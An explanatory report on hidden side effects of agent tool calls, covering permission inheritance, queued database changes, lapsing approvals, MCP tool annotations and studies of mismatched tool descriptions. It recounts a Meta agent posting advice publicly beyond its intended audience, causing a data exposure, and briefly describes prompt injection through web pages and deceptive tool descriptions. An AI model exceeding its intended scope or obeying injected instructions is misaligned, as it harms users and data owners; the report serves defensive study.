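Moving a file is the most common example. According to Google's permissions guide, when someone moves a file or folder in Drive, the new parent folder's permissions spread to it and everything inside it. If an agent moves a subfolder of 500 files into the shared folder above, it creates up to 106,000 new pairings of a person with a file they can access. The move request lists only the item and its destination, not the people whose access will change. A move can also take access away, for instance when a file goes from a folder whose members can edit it to one whose members can only read it.

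Moving a file into a shared folder may also expose it to later changes in the folder's permissions. The owner of a Drive file can turn off the setting that lets editors share it. Before September 2025, changes to a shared folder's access applied to such a file only if the file's owner made them. According to the University of Michigan's guidance for its users, if the owner moved the file into the folder after the new rule took effect, later changes now apply no matter who makes them. An editor who can't share the file directly may therefore be able to share it by sharing the folder.

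A new account that looks empty can also come with permissions. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a new user with the same name as a deleted one can inherit the deleted user's rights, because old grants may still refer to that name.

### Removing access

Removing someone from a group ends all the access that the group provides, not only the access the caller meant to remove. Google allows one access group to serve several resources or even several projects, so an agent that removes a contractor from the group to end their access to one project may end their access to the others too. Removing a service account can interrupt a running service. If the group also assigns licences, the person loses the licence, and some services later delete data as a result.

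Removing someone from a group can let them do more. Google distinguishes access groups from enforcement groups, which apply restrictions such as mandatory two-step verification. Removing a person from an enforcement group lifts the restriction. Adding someone to a group can also take away access they already had. Microsoft warns that in Entra, access might be blocked for a user who belongs to more than 2,048 groups, counting nested ones.

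Often, though, a removal changes nothing, because access lasts until every path to it is gone. In the folder example, if 5 of the 12 people also belong to the nested group, removing them from the outer group doesn't change their access. Microsoft gives a similar example for Azure, in which a user has the Reader role for one part of a subscription and the more powerful Contributor role for the whole subscription. Removing the Reader role changes nothing, because it had no effect. In Kubernetes, members of the group `system:masters` bypass all permission checks, even after someone deletes their role bindings, the records that normally give users their rights.

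Some removals take effect late. Changes to Entra administrator roles may take 15 minutes or a new sign-in to apply. Google warns that changes made in an outside directory can take several hours to reach its access groups, and that some directories never pass deletions on. A check right after a removal can show access that will soon end or access that will remain until somebody notices it.

### Checking effective access before a change

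The Google Cloud command `gcloud asset get-effective-iam-policy` reports the policies a resource inherits. According to Google Cloud's *View effective IAM policies*, it covers only allow policies, so it leaves out denials. "Effective" refers to inheritance, so the caller still has to work out who is in each group and what each permission implies. Viewing inherited policies also requires permission on the parent, which an agent confined to one project may lack.

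Google Workspace's *Indirect membership visibility and membership hierarchy APIs now generally available* (2021) announced requests that reveal a group's indirect members. According to HexDocs' *GoogleApi.CloudIdentity.V1.Api.Groups*, the membership check works only on certain paid editions and counts only memberships that the caller is allowed to view. In Entra, every report stops at 1,000 rows, so the list for a large group may be incomplete.

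Drive's `permissionDetails` field shows whether a permission on a file is inherited, but a group appears as a single entry however many people it contains. In Kubernetes, the command `kubectl auth can-i` checks whether an account may perform a particular action. For an agent that may create Pods but not read Secrets, the result for reading Secrets would be "no". This is correct for a direct request, but the agent could still obtain Secrets through a Pod it creates.

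All these reports describe current access, but a caller can combine them to predict what a change would do. Before sharing a folder, an agent can list the group's direct and indirect members and count the files. Before moving a file, it can compare the destination's permissions with the file's. If it isn't allowed to see some of this information, it should treat the extent of the change as unknown and ask someone who can see it.

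The same check is worthwhile when an agent only gives advice. In March 2026 a Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question from an internal forum. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the agent posted its answer on the forum, although only the engineer was meant to see it. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could access company and user data they were not authorised to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that no user data was mishandled.

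The Information, which first reported the case from internal documents, described the agent as acting without approval, but the only action by the agent in either account is the forum post. Neither account describes what the employee changed, so it's unclear whether inheritance, a group or an unexpectedly strong permission was responsible. A review of the agent's tool calls would have found a message and no change to anyone's permissions.

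## Shifted schedules and cancelled conditions

Some operations change a planned date or a condition that other people's work depends on, such as an approval, a legal hold or a colleague's promise to attend. These dates and conditions are part of the state, but an operation can change them without deleting anything at the time of the call, so nothing looks wrong at first. The loss appears when somebody relies on the date or condition, and that person is often not the one who made the call.

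### Linked tasks and typed dates

Planning software such as Microsoft Project calculates most dates from links between tasks. If testing can start only after building has finished, the user links the two tasks and enters their lengths, and Project calculates when testing starts. Moving one task therefore also moves the tasks that depend on it, directly or indirectly. In a plan with 200 linked tasks, one early change can shift the delivery date and most of the dates before it. Planners want this, but the tool description "set a task's start date" mentions a change to only one task.

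Typing a date also has a less obvious effect. According to Microsoft's *Set a task start or finish date (constraint) for a task*, Project adds a constraint that ties the task to the new date "even if the rest of the schedule changes". For a start date, Microsoft's *Constraint Type (task field)* gives the constraint as "Start No Earlier Than". If the preceding task finishes on day *F* and somebody has typed in day *C*, the next task starts on day:

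*S* = max(*F* + 1, *C*)

Suppose that building should take until day 10, so Project has put the start of testing on day 11. An agent that has to push testing back by two days types in day 13. What happens next depends on the builders:

| Building finishes on | Testing starts, with the link alone | Testing starts, with the typed date |
|---|---|---|
| day 7 | day 8 | day 13 |
| day 10 | day 11 | day 13 |
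| day 15 | day 16 | day 16 |

The constraint makes no difference if building runs late, but if building finishes three days early, the testers wait for five days, and so does everything after them. By then the person looking at the plan may not know that anyone typed a date. MPUG's *The Case of the Broken Task in Microsoft Project* traces a task that would not start any sooner to a "Start No Earlier Than" constraint. In May 2026 a user asked on Microsoft's forum why a task's date kept returning to one in 2025. Ng (2026), replying in *microsoft project dates contrained*, pointed to a constraint that Project can set automatically when somebody enters a date. Planview's *Task Constraint Types* documents the same behaviour in another planning product.

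Typing a date can also remove a constraint that somebody set on purpose, for instance because a contract fixes the day. Microsoft's *Changing a start date for a task constrained by a date* explains that Project's Planning Wizard then warns the user and offers to cancel the change. An agent that sets the date through code may never see that warning. A caller can record a target date without affecting the schedule by using Project's Deadline field, which just displays a warning sign if the task is scheduled to finish after that date.

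### Changes waiting in a queue

In Amazon's database service, RDS, a customer can apply a change to a database immediately or queue it for the next maintenance window, a regular period for disruptive work. According to AWS's *Using the schedule modifications setting*, applying one change immediately also applies every change in the queue.

Suppose that on Monday an administrator queues a move to a larger machine for early Sunday morning, because the move takes the database offline for a few minutes. At noon on Wednesday, an agent changes how long the database keeps its backups and sets `ApplyImmediately` to `true`. The agent's change needs no downtime, but the setting also applies the administrator's queued change, so the database goes offline in the middle of the working day. The agent could have found this out beforehand by running `describe-db-instances`, which lists queued changes under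 `PendingModifiedValues`.

Cancelling a queued change carries the same risk. AWS advises customers to cancel a change by setting the old value again with the immediate option. Combined with the rule about the queue, this implies that cancelling one of two queued changes will carry out the other.

AWS states in its description of the *applyImmediately* input that the setting covers "the modifications in this request and any pending modifications". But a developer who wraps the request in a tool for agents might shorten that description to "apply the change now", which would hide the effect on pending modifications from the agent. AWS also states that the changes happen asynchronously, so the agent may receive its success message before the database goes offline.

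Choosing to wait doesn't guarantee a delay either. RDS adds an extra storage volume and applies changes to some other settings immediately, whatever the caller chooses. Moving the maintenance window can also interrupt the service. According to an answer on AWS's help forum, *Cancel Scheduled Maintenance for AWS RDS*, RDS starts the pending actions immediately if the new window includes the current time.

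### UniSuper: a blank input and a one-year term

In May 2024 UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, lost one of its Google Cloud private clouds, a group of servers that ran only UniSuper's systems. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the loss to early 2023, when Google staff set up the private cloud with an internal tool. They left one input blank, so the system defaulted to a fixed one-year term with automatic deletion at the end. Google says this default was unknown at the time and that its staff had followed internal procedures.

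When the term ended, the system deleted the private cloud without warning UniSuper. Google notifies customers before deletions they have requested, but nobody had requested this one. The safeguard covered only one route to deletion, as did Railway's 48-hour delay, which at first applied only to deletions from the dashboard.

TechSpot reports that UniSuper lost access on 2 May and was back online on 15 May. TechSpot also reports that UniSuper lost its backups at Google, but Google says the backups in its separate storage service in the same region survived and, along with another company's backup software, helped speed up the recovery. Google has since retired the tool, checked all other private clouds for the same problem and corrected the behaviour that scheduled the deletion.

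When an agent leaves an optional input blank, it accepts the developers' default, even if the tool description doesn't mention one. Testing the new private cloud would not have helped, since it worked normally for a year. A state diff from the day of the setup, a year before the deletion, might have included the end date if the system stored it in a field the diff covered. Anyone who compared the new record with the request could then have asked where the date came from.

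### Files that expire after a licence

OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, may delete a person's files long after an administrator removes their licence. Microsoft's *Retention enforcement for unlicensed OneDrive accounts* (2026) sets out the stages. The dates in the last column are for a licence that an administrator removed on 1 August 2026:

| Time without a licence | Effect | Date |
|---|---|---|
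| 60 days | The files become read-only | 30 September 2026 |
| 93 days | Microsoft archives the files and users can't open them | 2 November 2026 |
| More than 365 days, with no payment for storage | Microsoft may delete the files | after 1 August 2027 |

A company can stop the process by restoring the licence or paying for the storage. If it does nothing, the policy applies automatically, except to education and government customers.

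The last stage also overrides other protections. Companies use retention policies and legal holds to preserve files they may have to produce later, for instance in court. Microsoft warns in its notice that it may delete unpaid accounts even if a retention policy or legal hold covers them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Delete Unlicensed OneDrive for Business Accounts* (2026) calls this the big difference from earlier practice, but considers a deadline reasonable and expects that few of these accounts contain anything valuable. That may be true overall, but accounts under a legal hold are more likely than most to contain something valuable.

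The effect of removing a licence has changed more than once while the operation has kept its name. In February 2025, Microsoft's *OneDrive retention and deletion* still stated that only deleting a user's account starts the clean-up of their OneDrive, and explicitly said that removing the licence does not. By May 2026, Microsoft's *Manage unlicensed OneDrive user accounts* described the stages at 60 and 93 days, but said that retention policies and holds would take precedence over any deletion. The June notice removed that protection for unpaid accounts. An agent that learned the 2025 rule in training would tell an administrator that removing a licence puts no files at risk. One that learned the May 2026 rule would know of the risk but assume that a legal hold prevents the deletion.

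The coming deletion would be hard to discover by inspecting the system. Microsoft's report on unlicensed accounts has a column for the scheduled deletion date, but according to the May page, the column may be empty if a hold applies to the account. Until Microsoft finishes introducing this part of the policy, the column is also empty for users who still have an account in their company's directory. The files disappear a year after the call that caused the deletion, and by then the person who removed the licence may have left the company.

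### Meetings that lose their acceptances

Other operations cancel a condition as soon as somebody calls them. When a person accepts a meeting, they accept it for a particular time. *Scheduling Extensions to CalDAV* (Daboo and Desruisseaux, 2012) is an internet standard for calendar servers that deliver invitations. It requires the server to reset the status of every attendee except the organiser to `NEEDS-ACTION`, as if they had never replied, whenever the organiser changes the meeting's start, end or duration. Changing the pattern of a repeating meeting has the same effect if it adds new dates or moves existing ones.

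If an agent shortens a one-hour meeting by five minutes to give the eleven people who have accepted it a break, all eleven acceptances lapse, even though anyone who is free for an hour is also free for 55 minutes. If the agent instead moves the meeting across town, the standard doesn't require the acceptances to be reset, even though some people may no longer be able to come. The server may still let the organiser's calendar program ask all eleven again.

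*iTIP* (Daboo, 2009), the standard for the messages that calendars exchange, leaves such cases to the organiser's judgement. Every event has a revision number, which must rise when the time changes or when the organiser believes that another change, such as a move to a distant location, will "jeopardize the validity" of the replies. Each reply includes the number of the revision it answers, so the organiser's program can recognise a late acceptance of the old version.

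Microsoft Outlook makes a similar distinction. *About meeting requests as informational updates and full updates* explains that after a change of date, time, time zone or recurrence, Outlook ignores earlier responses and attendees have to reply again. After a change of location, attendees who have already accepted don't have to reply. *Clearing Previous Responses* adds that the organiser's program should clear the responses only if the meeting is set to request them. The same edit can therefore clear the acceptances for one meeting but not for another.

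Resetting the replies makes sense, because someone who agreed to Tuesday has not agreed to Thursday. But an agent that checks only the meeting time will report success, and the organiser may not notice the problem until the meeting begins with half the invitees missing.

### Code approvals that lapse

GitHub can cancel approvals in much the same way, for security. Developers propose a change to a program in a pull request, and colleagues review it before anyone merges it into the main version. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an optional setting that dismisses stale approvals. When a reviewer approves a pull request, GitHub records the diff, the exact set of changes the reviewer saw. If the diff later changes, GitHub dismisses the approval and blocks the merge until somebody approves again. With this setting on, an agent that corrects one spelling mistake in an approved pull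 request may delay a release until the reviewers are back at work.

Pushing (uploading) new code is the most obvious way to make an approval stale, but clicking the "Update branch" button or merging a related pull request can also do it. According to GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), an approval can also become stale when the merge base changes, which is the last version that the proposed code and the main code had in common. GitHub added that approvals would survive in most cases where the new merge base introduces no new changes.

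Developers are still surprised when pull requests lose their approvals. In *Why are my reviews being dismissed in my pipeline*, Bazarova answers this question for customers of Gearset, which makes software for releasing code. A team approves several pull requests and merges the first, and all the others lose their approvals even though their contents have not changed. An agent that merged the first one would have had no reason to look at the rest.

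The cancellation is deliberate. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends the setting because without it a developer could get harmless code approved and then add something dangerous just before the merge. GitHub also offers a milder rule that keeps the old approvals but requires someone other than the person who last pushed to approve the latest version. GitHub considers dismissing old approvals safer for teams worried that people will add unapproved content to approved pull requests.

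A company should therefore keep the safeguard that cancels approvals when new commits arrive, and correct the tool's description. "Uploads commits to a branch" omits the cancellation, which matters to everyone waiting for the release. The description should also cover repositories where the safeguard is off, because the approvals remain and the new code may reach the main version without a review.

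Restricting who may dismiss reviews probably doesn't solve this problem. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) announced in July that administrators can choose which people, teams and apps have that permission. An agent without that permission can't dismiss an approval directly, but if it can push code, it can presumably still make the approval stale.

### Replacing a record or updating part of it

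An update can also cancel a setting because the caller left it out. Programs that communicate over the web commonly use two methods to change a stored record, PUT and PATCH. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) defines PUT as a request for the server to replace the record's state with the version the caller sends. *PATCH Method for HTTP* (Dusseault and Snell, 2010) added PATCH to change only part of a record, because PUT allowed only complete replacement.

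Take an invented calendar in which an agent has to move an event from 14:00 to 15:00. It sends this:

```json
{"title": "Budget review", "start": "15:00"}
```

The result depends on how the server treats the fields that are missing from the request:

| Field | Before | After replacement | After partial update |
|---|---|---|---|
| `title` | Budget review | Budget review | Budget review |
| `start` | 14:00 | 15:00 | 15:00 |
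| `location` | Room 4 | empty | Room 4 |
| `visibility` | private | calendar's default | private |
| `attendees` | Ana, Ben, Chi | none | Ana, Ben, Chi |

Both calls succeed and set the correct time, but the replacement also makes changes nobody requested. It removes the event's room and attendees, and if the calendar shows events to the whole company by default, everyone can now see a meeting that was private.

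A careful caller reads the whole record first, changes one field and sends everything back. That keeps the room, but it can erase changes other people have made in the meantime. Suppose the agent wants to change only the room, and Ben accepts the invitation after the agent reads the event. The agent's copy still lists Ben as undecided, so sending it back would undo his acceptance. Daboo and Desruisseaux include a remedy for calendars, in which the server supplies a tag with each event and the caller returns the tag with its update. Replies from attendees do not change the organiser's tag, so the server accepts the update and keeps Ben's reply. If somebody has edited the event itself, the tag no longer matches and the server rejects the update.

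Partial updates are safer, but they can still delete entries from a list. According to *Events*, Google's reference page for partial updates, Google Calendar keeps any field the caller leaves out but replaces the old list with any list in the request. If Ana, Ben and Chi are already invited to the budget review, the agent has to send all four names to add Dee. Sending only Dee's name removes the other three.

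A caller also can't rely on the method's name. OpenStack, an open-source project for cloud software, says in its guidelines that a service can accept a PUT with missing fields and leave those fields unchanged. It calls this behaviour unstandardised and warns that it can lose updates. An agent often doesn't see which method a tool uses, and the tool's description may not help. Google's *Calendar.Events.Update*, a reference page for Java programmers, describes the method as "Updates an event" and doesn't explain what happens to fields that the caller omits. Glean's *Patch event*, the documentation of a calendar tool for AI agents, is more useful because its description of the attendee list includes the words "Replaces existing attendees", which are enough to disclose the side effect.

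## Tool descriptions and safety labels, and how often they are wrong

Before it calls a tool, an agent usually knows only what the developer has written about it. The server, which is the program that offers the tools, sends a definition of each one to the client, the program that runs the agent. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition contains a name, a description and an input schema, which is a formal list of the inputs and their types. It may also contain a display title, icons, a schema for the output, and annotations, which are labels for the tool's behaviour. For a tool that uploads code to GitHub, an invented definition might look like this:

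```json
{
  "name": "push_commits",
  "description": "Uploads commits to a branch",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "branch": {"type": "string"},
      "commits": {"type": "array"}
    }
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": false,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of how well developers describe MCP tools, treats choosing a tool as a decision under incomplete information because the definition leaves out the tool's code. Shi and colleagues point out that MCP also has no built-in way to check a definition against the code.

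The specification's guidance for developers does cover one kind of delayed effect. If a tool creates something that the server will later discard, such as a shopping basket, the tool's description should say how long the server keeps it. The suggested wording is "baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity". An agent could not learn this from the input schema or from a successful call.

### The four labels

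MCP introduced its labels in March 2025. The Model Context Protocol schema defines them as follows, and the last column gives the project's own examples of what a client might do:

| Label | Meaning if true | Default | Possible use by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates; if false, it only adds things | true | Show a warning first |
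| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

By default, a client has to assume that an unlabelled tool changes things, possibly destructively, and that repeating a call is unsafe. The specification's example tool, `get_weather`, has no labels, so a client that followed these defaults strictly would ask for permission before every call to it. The Model Context Protocol project reported in a March 2026 blog post that many servers come without labels and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

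Clients most often use the labels to decide whether to ask a person before running a tool. The specification recommends that someone always be able to refuse a call, but it leaves the design of the prompts to the client. A client might run a tool labelled read-only without asking and show a dialog before running one labelled destructive. OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI may approve read-only tools automatically if the user has chosen a permissive setting, according to the blog article *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026). Codex CLI relies for security on a sandbox, which restricts what programs can do on the user's computer. Such a sandbox can stop a tool from deleting local files, but it can't control a business rule on a company's server.

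### Why the labels are only hints

Every label has "hint" in its name because MCP's developers could not agree that anyone should rely on it. During discussion of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers. The specification now requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides which servers it trusts. The March post acknowledges that most clients trust any server that somebody has installed.

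The rule is meant to guard against deliberately false labels. It gives less protection against honest mistakes, because a client will accept a wrong label from a server it trusts. A correct label can also become wrong later. In the ServiceNow example, one workflow lowers a user's clearance when they are assigned a fourth asset, and a second removes assets when the clearance drops. Before an administrator switches on the first workflow, a developer can correctly label the tool that assigns assets as idempotent, since assigning the same laptop twice has no more effect than assigning it once. After the workflow is on, a client that relies on the label may retry a call that seems to have failed, and each retry can lower the user's clearance again.

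### Safe methods and Google Web Accelerator

The web has had a similar convention for much longer. Every HTTP request names a method, such as GET to fetch a page or POST to submit a form. The standard *HTTP Semantics* calls a method safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the client neither asks for nor expects a change on the server. GET is safe. The distinction is meant to let programs such as search engines fetch pages automatically without doing harm.

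Safe requests can still have side effects. For example, a server may log each request or charge an advertiser when somebody clicks an advertisement. The standard permits this because the client did not ask for the side effect and so isn't responsible for it. Site owners must not let a GET request carry out an unsafe action such as a deletion.

By 2005, many sites had been breaking that rule for years without much trouble. They used ordinary links for "delete", which browsers follow with a GET request, and often added a JavaScript confirmation box. That May, Google released Web Accelerator, which sped up browsing by fetching linked pages before the user clicked on them. It fetched "delete" links too. Its requests included the user's login, so sites treated them as clicks, and the confirmation box never appeared because the program didn't run the script. Users of Backpack, an online organiser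 made by 37signals, lost pages this way.

Web Accelerator did what the HTTP standard allows, and the sites were at fault. Their mistake had been almost harmless while people did the clicking, because a person can read the word "delete" and answer a confirmation box. Tools built for people can fail in the same way when an agent starts to call them. A client that skips confirmation for every tool labelled read-only relies on every developer to have used the label correctly, just as Web Accelerator relied on every site to use GET correctly.

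One advantage of HTTP over MCP's labels is that the method is part of the request, so a site can refuse to delete anything in response to a GET. An MCP label is a separate statement about the tool, and a wrong one doesn't change what the code does.

### What four yes-or-no labels cannot express

Even accurate labels carry little information. Destructive and idempotent have a meaning only for tools that are not read-only, so the labels can distinguish 2 + 2<sup>3</sup> = 10 kinds of tool. Several operations from the earlier sections would probably get the labels in the middle column below:

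| Operation | Read-only / destructive | What the labels leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Upload a spelling correction to an approved pull request | no / no | The approval lapses |
| Share a folder with a group | no / no | 212 people can open 3,000 files |
| Send an email | no / no | Nobody can undo it once the recipient has read it |
| Delete a storage volume | no / yes | The backups go too |
| Remove a user's licence | no / yes | The user's files may disappear a year later |

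An action can be irreversible without being destructive. Sending an email can't be undone, but it isn't destructive by MCP's definition because it adds a message and destroys nothing. Kovalenko and Redchych nevertheless classify it as destructive.

The code upload is harder to label. A developer thinking only of its direct effect, adding commits, would set `destructiveHint` to false. A developer who knew about the lapsed approval might set it to true, because the tool doesn't only add things. The client would then show a warning before every upload, including the many that cancel nothing, and the warning would not mention approvals. The agent would need a sentence in the description or a fuller specification of the tool's effects to learn about the approval.

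A label also applies to the whole tool, while the effects depend on the particular call. One example in the specification is `execute_sql`, which runs any database command the caller supplies, whether it counts customers or deletes them. Only the most cautious labels are accurate for such a tool, so a client will ask for approval as often for harmless queries as for deletions, and people will get used to clicking "yes". The developer can avoid this by offering separate tools for queries and changes. Separate tools wouldn't have helped with Atlassian's deletion API, where the same request removed an app or a whole site depending on the identifier.

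The risk of a call also depends on which other tools the agent has. A tool that searches email is fairly harmless alone, but an agent that can also read web pages and send messages might follow instructions hidden in a page and send private emails to a stranger. The March post makes this point and adds that labels on a single tool can't express this risk.

### Proposals for more labels

The March post listed five open proposals for new labels or closely related features, including labels for secret data, unsafe output, and the trustworthiness and sensitivity of what a tool handles. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a discussion group in April 2026, lists six proposals, of which four are active drafts. One of the four would add checks before a call. The group is also discussing whether labels should be able to change between calls, which might help with tools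 like `execute_sql`, and whether a tool's response should have labels.

In late November 2026, Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals contained none of these proposals. The July 2026 specification and the draft that follows it still have the same four labels. The next version is planned for 30 March 2027, and a proposal for a new label would have to be final by about mid-January to be included.

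Users disagree about whether more labels are worthwhile. According to the March post, developers of autonomous agents find confirmations a nuisance and prefer sandboxes, while large companies want a much richer set of labels. For each proposed label, the maintainers ask what a client would do differently because of it. Few clients do much with the existing labels. At the time of the post, none showed them to users in approval prompts, and about 17% of users had turned on GitHub's read-only mode, which is, according to the post, the closest thing in use to filtering tools by label.

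### Checking descriptions against code

A description can carry much more than a label, if it is accurate. Shi and colleagues measured how often it isn't. Their study covers names, input schemas and descriptions, which they treat together as the tool description, and leaves out the four labels. For a tool *T*, they write Φ for what the tool does for its caller and Ψ for its effects on the environment. They define description-code inconsistency (DCI) as:

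DCI(*T*) := (Φ<sub>claim</sub> ≠ Φ<sub>act</sub>) ∨ (Ψ<sub>act</sub> ⊈ Ψ<sub>claim</sub>)

The first condition covers any difference between a tool's claimed and actual functions, and the second is the earlier test for undeclared side effects. A tool is therefore inconsistent if its description lists a function it lacks, but not if the description warns of an effect that never occurs.

The definition gives seven subtypes, four for mismatched functionality and three for undeclared side effects. Shi and colleagues found real tools of every subtype, some of which belong to more than one:

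| Subtype | The description | The code |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Echoes a message | Also returns a secret key from the server |
| Overclaimed function | Asks for approval before submitting an exchange order | Submits the order without asking |
| Misclaimed function | Returns weather forecasts | Looks up exchange rates |
| Ambiguous function | "Process some data." | Puts two inputs into a fixed sentence |
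| Resource overconsumption | Returns the text of a document | Also saves intermediate files |
| State mutation | Saves generated code to a file | Also changes the file's permissions |
| Data leakage | Converts a local PDF file | Uploads the file to an outside service |

To find such cases in large numbers, they built DCIChecker, which analyzes a server's code without running any tool. It finds where developers register tools and extracts each tool's description and the function it calls. That function often calls others in the same project, so DCIChecker follows the calls up to three levels deep and collects the code it finds. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests and file deletions, with their inputs where it can determine them. Three levels are enough for most tools. Only 4.7% of the calls that lead beyond the third level go to more of the project's own code.

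DCIChecker then prompts an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, twice, once to judge whether the description and the collected code are consistent and once to judge whether they are inconsistent, because the model's answer depends on how the question is worded. If the two answers differ, even if only about the subtype, a third prompt gives the model both sets of reasons and requests a final decision.

This makes a large difference. Two researchers checked 400 pairs of description and code by hand, with a third to settle disagreements, and judged 197 of them inconsistent. The model flagged 97 of the 400 when asked about consistency and 250 when asked about inconsistency, as one can work out from the published rates:

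| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about consistency | 95.88% | 47.21% |
| Asking about inconsistency | 78.80% | 100.00% |
| Both, with a final decision | 96.00% | 97.46% |

Precision is the share of flagged tools that really are inconsistent with their descriptions, and recall is the share of inconsistent tools that the method flags. A model asked only once whether a tool does what its description says is likely to miss many mismatches.

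The recall of 97.46% is too high for the collection as a whole, however. Half of the 400 pairs came from tools that DCIChecker had flagged and half from tools it had passed, but in the full collection it passed almost eight times as many as it flagged. It was wrong about 8 of the 200 flagged pairs and 5 of the 200 passed ones. Applying those rates to the 1,907 tools it flagged and the 15,123 it passed gives:

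- correctly flagged: 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831
- missed: 15,123 × 5/200 ≈ 378
- recall: 1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%

This estimate is rough because it depends on only five errors. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate implies a recall between about 68% and 94%. On these figures, about 2,200 of the audited tools (13%) are inconsistent, rather than the 11.2% that DCIChecker found.

### How many tools have misleading descriptions

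Shi and colleagues applied DCIChecker to 19,200 tools from 2,214 public servers:

| Finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tools without any description | 2,170 | 11.3% of all tools |
| Inconsistent tools | 1,907 | 11.2% of the 17,030 audited |
| Tools whose main fault is an undeclared side effect | about 473 | 2.8% of the 17,030 audited |
| Servers with at least one inconsistent tool | 775 | 35.0% of all servers |

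Developers may be leaving out the descriptions by accident because of how the programming kit works. In Python, the kit can take a tool's description from the comment at the top of the function, so if the developer hasn't written a comment, the tool has no description.

The most common fault is overclaiming, which makes up 35.4% of the cases. Undeclared side effects make up 24.8%, and an agent with 50 tools drawn at random from this collection would have between one and two of them on average. But 183 servers, 8% of the total, account for 60% of the inconsistent tools, so many agents would have none and a few would have many.

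The 2.8% figure is probably too low even for the code that DCIChecker examined, because each case counts only under its main subtype. The tool that submits exchange orders without approval also has an undeclared side effect, but if its main subtype is overclaiming, it isn't part of the 24.8%. Similarly, a tool that is described as a search but deletes a file would count as misclaimed. The prompts also define state mutation as a permanent change "when description implies read-only", which could lead the model to pass a tool that is described as updating one record but also changes another. On the other hand, the figure may include some cases of resource overconsumption that involve heavy processor use but no lasting change.

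A larger gap is that DCIChecker reads only the server's own code. Many MCP servers do little more than pass requests to somebody else's system. A tool that updates ServiceNow incidents, for example, would send the new values to ServiceNow, as its description says, so DCIChecker would find nothing to flag. The 75 or more undisclosed changes come from rules inside ServiceNow. The same applies to a tool that wraps Railway's `volumeDelete` request or Amazon's `ApplyImmediately` setting. The 2.8% therefore leaves out most of the cascades, inherited permissions and lapsed approvals that make operations hard to predict. The true share of tools with hidden side effects must be higher, but the study gives no basis for estimating by how much.

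The sample is also limited to public servers written in Python, the language of nearly 40% of working MCP servers. A company's internal tools could be better or worse. The figures are not weighted by use, so a server that nobody has installed counts as much as a popular one.

### An earlier count by server

A study from February 2026 reached a similar-looking figure by a different route. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, examined 10,240 servers with a program called MCPDiFF. It uses a language model to list the features it finds in a server's code and the features in its documentation, and calculates what share of the code's features the documentation mentions:

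| Share of features documented | Servers | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5,303 | 51.8% |
| 80% or more | 3,544 | 34.6% |
| 40% to 80% | 1,079 | 10.5% |
| Less than 40% | 314 | 3.1% |

Li and colleagues count the last two rows, about 13% of the servers, as substantially mismatched. The 35% that Shi and colleagues report is consistent with this, because a server with thirty tools and one misleading description counts toward the 35% but probably not toward the 13%.

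MCPDiFF has a serious weakness as a way to judge what an agent knows. It takes documentation from README and manifest files, which introduce a whole project to human readers, but the agent chooses tools by their individual descriptions. For example, the study found that the documentation for `longport-mcp` leaves out the functions for submitting and cancelling stock orders. The agent could still know what the tool that submits orders does if that tool has a clear description of its own. Li and colleagues also ignore overclaiming by design, and they report no test of MCPDiFF's accuracy. Shi and colleagues could find no version that ran in their setting, so they rebuilt it from the published method. Their version detected 90 of their 197 confirmed cases, though the original might have done better.

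The study is still useful for comparing servers with each other. Popularity is a poor guide to how well a server is documented. Among servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars, 53% document every feature, compared with only 29% of those with 1,000 to 9,999 stars. The worst mismatches are rarer among popular servers, and none of the 19 with at least 10,000 stars was in the lowest group. This is probably because popular projects have more features, so their documentation is more often incomplete but rarely very inaccurate. Mismatch rates also differed by marketplace, with 22% of servers substantially mismatched on one of the three studied, compared with 11% and 14% on the others.

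Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tool that looks up a user's profile and also records the time of the visit. HTTP would allow this in a safe request, as it allows a log entry. Under MCP's definition the tool isn't read-only, because it modifies a record, but many developers would label it read-only without hesitating. Whether this matters depends on what else uses the record. If a nightly job closes accounts that nobody has accessed for a year, an agent that looks up every profile will keep them all open.

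### Careless and deliberate errors

Most of these mismatches could be unintentional. Shi and colleagues found that, on servers with several inconsistent tools, 66% of those tools had the server's most common fault, which fits developers' habits better than malice. The researchers avoid accusing individual developers, and neither study estimates how many of the errors are deliberate.

A mismatch between a tool's description and its code seldom proves that the developer meant harm. The tool that returns a secret key with every message might have been written to steal the key, or it might contain leftover debugging code. A dishonest developer can also manipulate the agent with a description that doesn't misstate what the code does, such as by praising the tool so that the agent prefers it to others. *MCPXKIT* (2025), which presents a toolkit for testing MCP's security, reports that agents often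 choose and run tools based only on their descriptions, and that two kinds of attack exploiting this succeeded more than 70% of the time.

The remedy depends on why the description is wrong. Developers can prevent stale descriptions by updating the text whenever they change the code, and marketplaces can check that the description matches the code before publishing a server. A dishonest operator can pass that check and then run different code, because the agent's client can't check what code a remote server runs. To protect against this, users have to limit what the tool can access. The MCP project recommends network controls or a sandbox when someone needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out.

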